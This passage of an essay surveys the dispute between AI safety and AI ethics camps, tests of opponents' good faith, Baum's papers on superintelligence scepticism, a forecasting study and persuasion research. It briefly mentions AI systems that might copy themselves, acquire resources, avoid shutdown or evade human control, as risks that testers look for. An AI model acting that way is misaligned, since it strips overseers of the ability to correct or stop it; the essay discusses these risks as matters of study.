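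People in AI ethics also describe poor treatment. Safety advocates have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or arguments about status, and some have gloated over their own media coverage. This conduct counts against the belief, common among safety advocates, that nearly all the hostility comes from the other side. Safety advocates, for their part, complain that critics call their worries a fetish or a religion instead of answering them. Some confusion about who started the hostility is understandable, because bloggers, anonymous trolls and machine learning researchers outside both camps also attack AI ethics, and their targets may reasonably blame the safety community for people only loosely connected to it.

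Bristow and colleagues faced Critch's problem, since describing the two stereotypes might spread them. They told readers short of time to skip the descriptions and read the section that debunks the stereotypes. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which was considerate but means outsiders can't verify several of the worst complaints.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to disagree most about whether people will eventually build AI agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally expect it, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of their quarrel over money, urgency and good faith follows from this. They also have different values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already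 disadvantaged. Civility won't remove these differences, but it may stop people from mistaking them for malice.

Some of the irritation comes from vocabulary, which is easier to change. "Near-term" can imply that people who care about discrimination are short-sighted, and using "safety" only for extinction risks suggests that a biased police algorithm isn't dangerous to the people it misidentifies. Critch has spent years urging people to call AI risk "existential" or "large scale" instead of "long-term".

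Bristow and colleagues also report that some ethics researchers want safety advocates to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real. Advocates can grant that this sometimes happens without giving up anything they believe.

### What the two camps could do together

Bristow and colleagues recommend that governments give different teams responsibility for different kinds of harm, so that the two concerns don't compete for one team's time. They also suggest joint projects, and point to open letters that asked for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for limits on non-consensual deepfakes, and for legal protection for independent testers. Legal protection for testers is especially promising, because an outsider who can examine an AI system without fear of a lawsuit might find racial bias or an attempt to evade human control.

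Bristow and colleagues want the camps to test their factual disagreements, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their experiments on distraction, one of the most bitter disputes. Bristow and colleagues also ask people to act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. An ethics researcher might acknowledge that recent progress in AI isn't all hype, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who shrug off harms short of extinction. Such admissions are persuasive because listeners don't expect them from the speaker. The final suggestion is to give the public more say over AI, for example through citizens' assemblies, which is close to what Ngo means by legitimacy.

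Some people reject bridging the divide, or deny that both sides have something valuable to offer. Bristow and colleagues believe these people are a minority, but they cite no survey, and their sources for the objection are among those they withheld.

A more ambitious proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. Its author argued that the camps needn't agree on whether AI is stupid or nearly superintelligent, because either way the harm comes from a few companies with too much unaccountable power. The camps could therefore campaign together to slow research, reduce hype and increase public scrutiny. The author, who worked on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), said a much smaller coalition had held that technology back for at least a decade.

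One reader worried that coalition members might start avoiding true statements that their allies would find weird. Another answered that allies also bring knowledge a movement lacks. Both could be right. An alliance for a single purpose, such as protecting independent testers, would limit the problem because its members could keep disagreeing about everything else.

The proposal is also in tension with Critch's. It would unite ethics and safety advocates against the AI companies, which its author calls "agents of doom", and so would reduce hostility between the two groups but increase it towards the companies. A coalition could avoid this by organising around a demand that a company can meet. If OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to protect independent testers, for example, the coalition could say so publicly and move on to the companies that hadn't.

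## Are opponents honest sceptics or organised campaigners?

Patient answers and friendly offers work best on opponents who mean what they say. Some industries have spent decades casting doubt on dangers that their own experts took seriously, and some AI safety advocates think the AI industry is already doing the same or will. If so, steelmanning an industry spokesperson wastes time and makes an organised campaign look respectable, but advocates who are mistaken about this are accusing honest people of fraud.

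Seth Baum, who directs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, set out this worry in two papers in 2018. One describes how companies have used doubt as a political tool, and the other lists ways to resist it.

### What the tobacco and oil companies did

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from "politicised" scepticism, which people voice to achieve something else. He admits that one remark can have both aims, and that people may sincerely hold a doubt that happens to suit their employer.

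His main precedent is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American tobacco companies set up in 1954. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was already substantial, though weaker than it is now. The committee promoted scientists whose views made the question look open, and journalists reported a debate between two camps. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

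The oil industry behaved similarly. Researchers found far more doubt about climate change in ExxonMobil's newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents and scientific papers. Five energy company presidents reportedly admitted off the record that competition forced them to suppress the truth.

Baum thinks such campaigns succeed partly because companies can outspend their critics. The tuna industry, for example, reportedly spent $25 million on advertisements attacking research into mercury poisoning. A leading researcher had received less than that in mercury grants over his whole career. Baum thinks the campaigns also succeed because journalists like to present two sides, scientists dwell on what they don't know, and some regulators can't act until they have strong proof of harm.

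An opponent can be both an honest sceptic and part of an organised campaign. C. C. Little, who led the tobacco committee, was a distinguished geneticist who believed that cancer came from hereditary weakness, and he may well have been sincere. A company that wants doubt can create it without bribing anyone to lie, by finding a scientist who already disagrees with the majority and paying to bring that scientist's views to a larger audience.

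In 2018 Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, and he didn't accuse the AI industry of running such a campaign. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, apologised after publishing a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Baum did see hints of politics. AI researchers had lost funding in earlier decades after grand predictions failed, so some had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence. He also noted that executives at Google's parent company and Facebook had dismissed the danger.

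He expected a campaign to work unusually well if one came:

- The people who know most about building advanced AI are often the people who profit from it. Baum compares this to leaving the study of smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
- Many computer scientists were already sceptical, so companies would have plenty of independent voices to quote.
- Nobody can settle the question by experiment before someone builds a superintelligence.
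- Google and Facebook, unlike the tobacco companies, help to decide what the public reads.

He also predicted the opposite tactic, in which AI companies would talk about the danger to look responsible and avoid regulation. Critics now accuse the industry of using both tactics.

### Baum's countermeasures

People find it hard to discard false information even after they accept a correction. In one experiment, psychologists told people a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, then told them that there had been no such chemicals. The participants agreed, but still gave the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum therefore prefers to stop false claims from spreading in the first place. He proposes five ways to prevent them and four ways to correct them:

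| Measure | Precedent or evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teach prominent commentators | Climate scientists briefed television weather forecasters | Busy people rarely revise their views |
| Impose reputational costs | US state legislators warned about fact-checkers made fewer false statements | Can sour relations with AI developers and make the critic look hostile to free speech |
| Mobilise against companies that mislead | Google staff protested against a military AI project | Companies may respond by exaggerating their virtue |
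| Steer journalists towards constructive debates | Climate reporters can cover carbon taxes instead of whether warming is real | Someone has to decide which questions are open |
| Make deception illegal | The tobacco judgment | Slow, and courts can't easily establish facts about a future technology |
| Build and publicise expert consensus | Telling people about the climate consensus increased belief in climate science | Experts on superintelligence don't agree |
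| Address people's motives for disbelief | People accept threatening facts more readily after affirming their own worth | Outsiders can only infer motives |
| Warn people in advance | Studies of inoculation | The warning may misdescribe an honest opponent |
| Explain errors in detail | Refutations work well in science classes | They need a patient audience |

Baum mentions most of the drawbacks, but not the ones listed for constructive debates and advance warnings. There is less evidence for the preventive measures than for the corrective ones. In its summary of the paper, also called *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, GCRI explains that researchers had written little about prevention, so Baum "had to be a bit more creative".

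Baum takes the idea of reputational costs from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who studied false claims about American healthcare reform. One claim was that President Obama's plan would create "death panels" to deny care to the elderly. Nyhan traced it to the writer Betsy McCaughey, who had won a magazine award in the 1990s after making false claims about President Clinton's plan. He concluded that shaming the source of a false claim might work better than correcting everyone who hears it. Baum applies this to Steven Pinker, who had dismissed fears of superintelligence, and suggests spreading the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI".

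That slogan is a poor example of the idea. The legislators in the experiment faced an independent fact-checker who would rule on particular statements, but anyone who uses the slogan is judging a man's grasp of a whole subject without saying what he got wrong.

Baum is better on motives because he examines both camps. He writes that AI researchers may resist talk of catastrophe to protect their field, but that people who have devoted their lives to preventing catastrophes may be too quick to believe in one. He would begin by acknowledging what each group cares about. A speaker could tell AI researchers that their work does a lot of good before explaining why it might still be dangerous, or tell worried people that catastrophes deserve attention before explaining why this one may be unlikely.

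His constructive debates would be about questions such as how governments should regulate AI or what values it should have. Limiting debate to such questions is sensible when the facts are settled, but many opponents doubt that superintelligence is possible or dangerous. If journalists leave out the question of whether it is, they exclude these sceptics from the debate.

### Can a forecast be misinformation?

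Baum uses two definitions of misinformation. One is false or inaccurate information. The other, which he quotes, is "information that is initially presented as true but later found to be false". By the second definition, the losing side in every honest scientific dispute has spread misinformation.

He accepts this consequence. Some people say that superintelligence will arrive and others say it won't, so one group must be wrong, and he is willing to call that group's claims misinformation even though no one yet knows which group it is. By the same reasoning, Eliezer Yudkowsky is spreading misinformation if the risk turns out to be small. But no one can apply the label until the dispute is over, so it doesn't help anyone decide whom to correct today, let alone whom to punish.

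Baum recognises that the subject requires more caution than vaccines or Obama's birthplace, so his main example is a sentence he considers plainly false. In 2018 Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, partly because the concept was "barely coherent". Baum had counted 45 projects trying to build it, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. That refutes Pinker's first claim, but the second is an opinion, so even Baum's clearest example is only partly a factual error. Baum answers the second claim by pointing out that the field has its own journal and professional society. This is weak evidence that the concept is coherent, since astrology has them too.

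Some of his measures, such as detailed refutations, do no harm to honest doubters, who can read them and still disagree. Damaging opponents' reputations does harm honest doubters, because they fear ridicule as much as paid campaigners do, and perhaps more, since nobody pays them to put up with it.

Penalties can also make the consensus that Baum wants to build misleading. Suppose that 40 out of 100 experts think the risk is serious and 60 doubt it. If fear of ridicule silences half of the doubters, the public hears from 40 worried experts and 30 sceptics, so the worried experts appear to be a 57% majority. Agreement among experts is good evidence only when they can safely disagree, so the pressure that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described matters to people outside their field.

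Advance warnings raise a similar problem when they include a motive. Baum suggests warning people that they may hear that there are no projects to build general AI, explaining why that is false, and perhaps adding why people say it. Explaining the error helps listeners judge only that claim, but giving a motive may lead them to distrust everyone who makes any sceptical claim, including the sceptics who are right.

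These objections leave a narrower case for treating some opposition as misinformation, which doesn't cover predictions about superintelligence. When someone keeps repeating a specific false statement after seeing the evidence against it, advocates can fairly say so in public and expect the person's reputation to suffer.

### Yampolskiy's borrowed consensus

Three years later, in a 2021 survey, Roman Yampolskiy adopted Baum's countermeasures almost item by item. Baum had offered them as ways to reduce false beliefs on any side, but Yampolskiy recommended them as ways to reduce scepticism about AI risk, so he had already decided that the sceptics were wrong.

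He models his definition of "AI risk denial" on climate change denial, as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He reserves the harshest label for people who deny that existing AI systems pose risks, and concedes that doubts about future systems are more reasonable, since nobody can test a superintelligence yet.

Yampolskiy cites open letters and the growth of research centres devoted to AI safety as evidence of a consensus that AI is dangerous. Yet when sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents the researchers' views and wouldn't matter anyway, because scientists don't settle facts by voting. He can't count expert opinion as evidence only when it supports him. Counting only the opinions of safety researchers would also bias the result, because people who don't think there is a danger seldom choose a career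 in preventing it.

He also finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who holds this view will assume that every informed sceptic either isn't intelligent enough or hasn't read enough, and so will never treat a sceptic's doubts as evidence that the work is unpersuasive.

Other parts of his paper are fairer. He calls sceptics smart and ethical, credits earlier sceptics with restraining wild predictions about AI, and declares that as a safety researcher he benefits when his field grows. He also suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could weigh the evidence, since both camps are biased. He argues that developers should have to show that their products are safe, as makers of other products do. A sceptic could accept that demand without agreeing that extinction is likely.

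### When worried experts met sceptical forecasters

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) convened something close to Yampolskiy's jury. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study followed up on a tournament FRI had held in the summer of 2022, in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity.

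The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. The concerned participants were all specialists, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Together they looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One crux was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

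Neither group changed its estimate much. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would probably narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

A made-up example shows how resolving a good crux can leave most of a disagreement in place. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% thinks there is a 10% chance that testers will find a self-copying AI by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 1% if they did. To be consistent, the sceptic must lower the estimate to about 0.02% if testers find nothing, because 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02% is roughly 0.12%. Finding a self-copying AI would raise the sceptic's estimate about eightfold, but it would still be only a twentieth of the concerned group's.

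The groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would do humanity severe harm, meaning extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. It suggests that many of the sceptics doubted that disaster would come soon or be total more than they doubted that AI could be dangerous.

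This is good evidence that people can disagree enormously without anyone lying. People paid to cast doubt would have little reason to list discoveries that would change their minds, or to concede a 30% chance of severe harm. The sceptics' sincerity doesn't make their forecasts accurate, however. FRI also chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and superforecasters don't usually sell chips or run AI companies, so the study doesn't show whether industry lobbyists believe what they say.

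Unfamiliarity with safety concepts may be another innocent explanation for scepticism. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that those who knew least about these concepts worried least. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

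An expert who has never heard a standard argument can't be dishonestly ignoring it. "Denier" is also a poor description of the profession when 78% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, although someone can agree with that without thinking disaster is likely. The survey had 111 respondents, which is too few to draw many conclusions about particular kinds of expert.

Public opponents sometimes find more common ground than their readers expect. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years and possibly killing everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month, predicts much slower change. In November 2025 authors from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*.

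They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should be more open and accept audits. They disagreed about how soon radical change would come. Campaigners who only wanted to prevent regulation would be unlikely to have signed a call for audits. The essay also lists policies that some well-known opponents already support, which is more useful to advocates than a verdict on those opponents' sincerity.

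### The backlash of September 2026

None of this evidence concerns the accounts that attacked AI safety advocates after Jacob Coxon resigned. Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind those accounts. His investigation, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, appeared in the online newsletter *Model Republic* on 25 September.

Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems), and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine were old, but each surged just after Coxon's resignation on 8 September.

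Johnston traced much of the material to a loose network of accounts with links to the Trump administration, AI companies and the people who do political work for them. He names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a super PAC the firm helps fund. He also names two other groups that oppose regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Other accounts he names have no known industry ties, including a few on the left that regard safety fears as industry hype.

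Johnston has a stake in this dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. The accounts he studied were attacking people on his side. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

Because he searched for posts that made these attacks, his figures can't show what share of all critics have industry ties, or whether people without such ties were saying the same things just as often. Professional commentators also post a lot about whatever is in the news.

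The surge is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had received 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and we would expect critics to respond at once to such a prominent thread whether or not anyone had organised them. Better evidence would be a shared script, undisclosed payments, or identical wording that appeared before there was a public source to copy.

Johnston does show that several of the most vocal opponents had money or power at stake, which matters to readers who took them for ordinary members of the public. But Leading the Future campaigns openly, and Marc Andreessen has explained at length for years why he thinks regulation would lead to deaths. People who spend a fortune promoting an opinion usually hold it. The tobacco companies deserve their reputation because they concealed what they knew, but Johnston doesn't show that anyone in this network privately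 believes the warnings about AI.

### The same accusation against safety groups

Opponents make a similar accusation against the advocates. The Dossier, a newsletter that firmly supports the Trump administration, describes AI safety as a political project presented as neutral expertise. It says that wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a Kamala Harris supporter and early Anthropic investor, fund institutions that spread fear. In its account, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then propose rules that their own companies can afford and smaller rivals can't, and like-minded safety groups get to inspect everyone's AI systems.

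Parts of this are true. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, and he invested in Anthropic. Evaluators who share friends and funders with the companies they inspect have a conflict of interest that advocates should want to fix. Advocates should also answer Vice President Vance's question about why the largest companies are asking for regulation.

The rest of the Dossier's argument is incoherent. A cartel would need Anthropic and OpenAI to keep building, but Yudkowsky and MIRI want to shut both of them down. The Dossier complains that Amodei's plan would mean negotiating a deal with China, then calls the plan unilateral disarmament, although a deal with China would not be unilateral. It also treats Amodei's failure to condemn Coxon as suspicious, but a suspicious reader could have called a condemnation a cover-up.

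*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, makes a less partisan version of the charge when it claims that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work". It also says that political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union is focused on speculative future systems. That is a claim about the stories' effects, and it could be true even if everyone who tells them is sincere. Calling the work "intentional" is a claim about motive, which needs separate evidence.

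Both sides are organised and have rich donors, so an advocate who treats money as proof of bad faith has to accept The Dossier's conclusion as well as Johnston's. Organisation and funding explain why we hear an opinion so often, so an opinion we hear often may not be popular. We have to look at how people behave to find out whether they believe what they say.

### Tests of good faith

Advocates can ask several questions without guessing at anyone's private thoughts:

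1. Does the person say the same thing to different audiences? ExxonMobil failed this test. Outsiders can usually apply it only when documents become public, and the advocates whom Connor Leahy accused of tactical silence might fail it too.
2. Will they say what would change their mind, and do they respond if it happens? The participants in FRI's study did the first part. Opponents asked the same of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so the demand runs in both directions.
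3. Do they correct mistakes that anyone can check? Etzioni apologised for the comparison with Trump. Someone who has seen a list of projects to build general AI and goes on saying that there are none fails badly.
4. Do they disclose who pays them? Honest people can work for a company, but they have little reason to hide it.
5. Do they judge allies by the same standard? Johnston admits that his own side's funding deserves scrutiny. The Dossier examines Moskovitz's investments, then praises the heads of Nvidia and the software company Palantir for their courage without asking what they stand to gain.

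No single answer is decisive. A stubborn person may refuse to admit an error they sincerely don't see, and a campaign with a good press office can pass most of these tests. Repeated failures after someone has pointed them out are stronger evidence of bad faith. The tests are also easier to apply to individuals than to movements, because a dishonest campaign can quote honest scientists, as the tobacco companies may have done with Little.

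### How much a motive should count

If we do establish that a speaker has a strong motive, how much this should change our minds depends on whether we are relying on the speaker's word.

Suppose we think an AI system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and two people have examined it. An independent tester would call it safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. If the tester calls it safe, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and we should raise our probability that it is safe from 50% to 73%. A company spokesperson would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. If we hear only from the spokesperson, who calls it safe, the ratio is 1.1, and we should raise our probability from 50% to only 52%.

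The spokesperson's motive therefore makes the assurance nearly worthless as evidence of safety. It doesn't make the assurance evidence of danger, so it is a mistake to reason that an industry's denial proves its guilt. If the spokesperson unexpectedly calls the system dangerous, the ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1 in favour of danger, and we should be 91% sure that it is dangerous. Admissions against interest deserve great weight, but only if they really are against the speaker's interest, which is why people argue so bitterly about whether AI companies gain from warning of extinction.

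An argument is different because listeners can check its steps. Vance, for example, suspects that safety rules would protect large companies from small ones. If he had investments in a small AI company, that would be a reason not to take his word for it, but the rules might still have that effect. An advocate could find out by reading the bill to see which companies it covers and estimating what compliance would cost them.

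An opponent's motive is still a reason to check their argument more carefully, since a biased speaker may have selected evidence that suits them or left out the best objection.

Pinker's sentence about general AI is a good example. The philosopher Phil Torres suggested that Pinker dismissed the danger because it threatened his story of human progress. Baum repeated the suggestion but admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Torres may have been right, but the list of 45 projects would have shown that Pinker was mistaken whatever his reasons.

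## What experiments show about one-sided, weak and uncivil arguments

A list of 45 projects can prove Pinker wrong without persuading anyone who agreed with him. Psychologists and political scientists have run hundreds of experiments on what changes people's minds, but very few concern AI. Most of the experiments tested messages on topics such as health advice, consumer products and election candidates, and asked people for their opinions soon after they had read or heard the message.

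These studies often report a correlation, r, between the kind of message people received and how far they agreed with it afterwards. An r of 0 means the two kinds of message persuade equally well. If half of all participants end up agreeing, an r of 0.10 corresponds to 55% agreement among those who received the more persuasive message and 45% among the rest. Other studies report d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. For small effects, d is about twice r.

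### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A one-sided message ignores opposing arguments, while a two-sided message mentions them. Suppose an advocate wants independent tests of AI agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. A one-sided message would describe the break-in and ask for the tests. A two-sided message would add that some people, including LeCun, blame badly designed test environments. A refutational two-sided message would also answer that objection, for example by saying that companies will sometimes design environments badly, which is a reason to have outsiders check them.

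Research on American soldiers in the Second World War had suggested that one-sided messages work better on people who already agree, and two-sided messages on people who don't. In 1991 the communication researcher Mike Allen tested this idea in a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. He found that the results were explained by how a message treated objections, not by the audience's prior sympathies. Messages that answered objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that mentioned objections without answering them. Allen thought this fitted the "discounting hypothesis", that listeners trust a speaker less if they notice that the other side is missing. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had already found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 different messages, so the ranking doesn't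 depend on one well-written text.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 comparisons and about 20,000 participants. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages (r = 0.08, 42 studies), while messages that only mentioned objections were less persuasive than one-sided messages (r = -0.05, 65 studies). If half of all participants agreed, 54% would agree with a message that answered objections, compared with 46% for a one-sided message. For a message that only mentioned objections, the figures would be 47.5% and 52.5%.

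Individual studies vary widely around these averages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices that persuaders face, and calculated a prediction interval for each, the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall. For two-sided against one-sided messages, the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.27. That interval combines messages that answered objections with messages that didn't, but looking only at a particular kind of message or audience rarely made results more consistent. Of 93 such narrower averages, 90 still had intervals that included both gains and losses. An advocate who answers objections can therefore expect a slight advantage on average, but a particular audience may react the other way.

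If raising objections you can answer makes you more persuasive and raising those you can't makes you less so, the most persuasive policy is to choose objections with easy answers. The results could therefore tempt advocates into another form of filtering. But the experiments measured agreement and didn't check whether listeners ended up with accurate beliefs, so they give an honest advocate no reason to hide an unanswered objection. They also suggest that admitting one makes an advocate only slightly less persuasive.

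A LessWrong commenter who had spent years reading a blog that criticised reconstructions of past climates thought many of its criticisms were right. According to the commenter, some climate scientists wouldn't concede mistakes because they believed right-wing media would use any admission against them. The commenter agreed that the media would do this, but still preferred honesty, "even if it's bad for opinion polls". Whether to concede mistakes depends on how much an advocate values being trustworthy as well as being believed, which a prediction interval can't determine.

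Two-sided messages may be especially useful with people whose opinions rest on moral conviction, as those of many AI ethics critics do. *When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) reports research in which two-sided messages made such people more willing to consider the other side. That is far short of agreement, but it may be the most an advocate can hope for from a first conversation.

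*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, found that correcting false claims had large effects (d between 1.14 and 1.33). The false beliefs still persisted considerably (d between 0.75 and 1.06), and more so if people had thought up reasons for them. A detailed counter-message worked better than a label saying that the claim was wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. This supports answering Pinker with the list of projects rather than the slogan that he is unenlightened. But the research concerns factual errors, many of them in news reports, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely hasn't made that kind of error.

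### Plain conclusions and strong language

Nate Soares and other advocates of candour want people to state their real conclusion, and the meta-analyses give this some support. O'Keefe pooled 17 studies that compared messages with a stated conclusion to otherwise similar messages without one, such as AIDS advertisements that did or didn't recommend condoms. Stating the conclusion made messages more persuasive (r of about 0.10), and it seemed to help as much with people who opposed the speaker's view as with people who shared it. More specific recommendations were also more persuasive than vague ones, by about the same amount.

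The next table gives O’Keefe and Hoeken's figures for choices that advocates argue about. A positive number favours the option named.

| Choice | Comparisons | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 15 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| A stronger appeal to threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| A stated conclusion | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
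| A remedy that sounds effective | 24 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| More evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

These figures suggest that stating a conclusion, such as "I want an international ban", probably helps a little, while more intense language, such as "these lunatics are gambling with your children", had almost no effect on average. People who call for blunt speech often don't distinguish between the two.

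People respond better to a warning if they believe that the recommended action would work (see the row on remedies). Someone who says that extinction is nearly certain and that no law could prevent it gives listeners little reason to support a law. Advocates who believe that a treaty would work should explain how, but the finding doesn't justify pretending to believe it.

Of the 30 choices, including more evidence was one of only two whose interval excluded zero. This result probably applies to AI better than most of the others, because it appeared consistently across different topics. But the studies compared messages with more and less evidence, so they don't show that an advocate should pad a good case with poor arguments.

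### How a weak argument can lower belief

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis asked students about beliefs that almost nobody had heard questioned, for example that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who read no attack on a belief rated it about 12.6 on a 15-point scale, and those who read a strong attack rated it about 6.6. Reading supporting arguments before the attack raised the average only to about 7.4, while reading a few objections together with refutations raised it to about 10.3. McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a real one, and called it inoculation.

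John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 later tests in 2010. The average inoculated person resisted persuasion better than about two-thirds of people who had received nothing (d = 0.43). Inoculation also beat messages that only supported the existing belief, by a smaller margin (d = 0.22). It worked about equally well whether the later attack used objections people had already seen refuted or new ones.

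Advocates who use a bad argument can inoculate their audience by accident. Suppose someone who thinks AI is safe hears that AI will kill us because it will come to hate us:

1. The listener sees that software has no obvious reason to hate anybody, or reads a critic who points this out.
2. The listener now has a ready reply to warnings about AI, and expects to hear more bad ones.
3. A researcher later argues that an AI could harm people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with hatred.
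4. The listener takes this for the same argument and uses the same reply, which doesn't answer it.

The bad argument has prevented a better one from raising the listener's belief, but hasn't lowered that belief directly. Inoculation experiments usually supply a refutation, so they better match a listener who read the critic than one who thought about the argument alone. Severin Field suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that cartoonish versions of the danger, like the film *The Terminator*, may help explain why experts dismiss it, but his survey didn't test this.

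Both opponents and advocates can deliberately inoculate people against an argument, and the advance warnings that Seth Baum proposed use this method. Someone who tells an audience that "they'll claim AI will wake up and turn evil" prepares the audience to reject better arguments as well. Inoculation can protect a false belief as well as a true one, so it is what Scott Alexander calls symmetric. An advocate can use it fairly by answering the strongest version of the objection.

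A weak argument can also directly lower belief in the claim it supports, by suggesting that the speaker has no better argument. If a professor's reference for a student applying to study mathematics mentions only that the student is polite and punctual, readers conclude that the student isn't much good at mathematics. Politeness counts slightly in the student's favour, but readers expect a professor to mention mathematical ability if the student has it.

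Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high, and that a leading expert would have a strong argument 70% of the time if it were high and 30% of the time if it were low. The expert then gives only a weak argument, which has a probability of 30% if the risk is high and 70% if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 0.43. If the argument's content is slight evidence of high risk and multiplies the odds by 1.2, the combined ratio is 0.51, and the listener's belief falls from 20% to about 11%.

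Now suppose a stranger at a party makes the same weak argument. The listener thinks the stranger would have a strong one only 10% of the time if the risk were high and 5% of the time if it were low. Hearing no strong argument gives a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives 1.14, which raises the listener's belief to about 22%. The same argument does harm when it comes from someone the listener expected to have a better one.

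In experiments published in 2011, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people could judge an outcome less likely after hearing one weak reason to expect it than after hearing none. The researchers thought people focused on the weak reason and forgot about other possible causes. This is a mistake, since a weak reason is still a reason, but advocates have to allow for listeners who make it.

The quality of an argument matters more when the audience thinks hard about it, as people tend to when the subject affects them personally. In a 1984 experiment on a proposed university exam, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that students who had little at stake were impressed by the number of arguments, while students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to their quality. A long list of strong and weak arguments might therefore work in a short video but put off a committee's staff.

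### The dispute over an unconvincing book

Readers argued about this inference after a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wasn't convinced. On LessWrong, one commenter objected to treating a lack of proof as an argument against the book's thesis. The commenter imagined someone defending a wild idea before telescopes were invented, using a convoluted and possibly invalid argument. According to the commenter, a listener can disregard that argument but shouldn't count its weakness against the idea. Someone who remains unconvinced should say "my prior is low", meaning that the idea seemed unlikely to begin with.

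Another commenter replied that a book is different, because people who write a whole book will naturally collect the best arguments for their position. If those arguments still aren't convincing, the commenter would "actively consider that evidence against the position".

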